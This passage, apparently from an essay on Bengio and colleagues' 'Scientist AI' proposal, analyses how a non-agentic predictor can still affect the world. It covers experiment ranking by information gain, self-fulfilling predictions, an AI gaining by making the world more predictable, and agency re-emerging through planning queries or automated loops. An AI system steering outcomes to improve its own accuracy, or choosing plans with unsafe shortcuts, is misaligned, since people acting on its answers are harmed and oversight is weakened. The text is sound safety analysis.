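The system ranks experiments by *information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the theories. This measure ignores the size of the experiment. In the marsh example, draining half the marsh gains about 0.88 bits of information, and the less reliable test on 1% of the marsh gains about 0.46. A system that ranked only by information gain would recommend the large experiment, although the small one is worth 5.1 and the large one 3.65. A check for serious harm might not correct this, because draining half a marsh may fall below its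 threshold. An impact penalty on the choice of experiment would correct it, even though the system itself never acts.

People act on what the system tells them, so it still affects the world. Bengio and colleagues warn that a system trying to be accurate in the long run might benefit from making the world more predictable. A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts, for example by influencing an election. Bengio and colleagues would train the system on a fixed set of data, so that it gains nothing by changing events, and ask it what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. This resembles Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison with a world in which the AI never starts.

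That kind of question works well for facts that don't depend on the answer, such as whether a compound binds to a protein. It is less useful for predicting what will happen once doctors read the answer and prescribe the compound. If the imagined situation contradicts what the system already knows, the correct probability is undefined and any answer would satisfy the training objective. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a second copy of the system to judge whether releasing the answer would cause harm.

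Agency can return if someone asks the system for plans. A plan chosen because it is very likely to succeed may resemble a reward-maximizing agent's plan, including the unsafe shortcuts. A user could also keep asking what an agent would do next, carry out each answer automatically and feed the results into the next question. The combined system would be an agent, even if the part that answers questions has no goals.

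In Ginkgo's project, GPT-5 designed the experiments, robots ran them, and the results went back to GPT-5. Replacing GPT-5 with a Scientist AI would recreate much of the agency that the Scientist AI's designers removed, unless people decided which experiments to run. If one chemist spent a minute reviewing each of the 36,000 mixtures, it would take 600 hours, or fifteen 40-hour weeks. That would fit within the six months the project took, but a minute is little time to think about a mixture the chemist has never seen.
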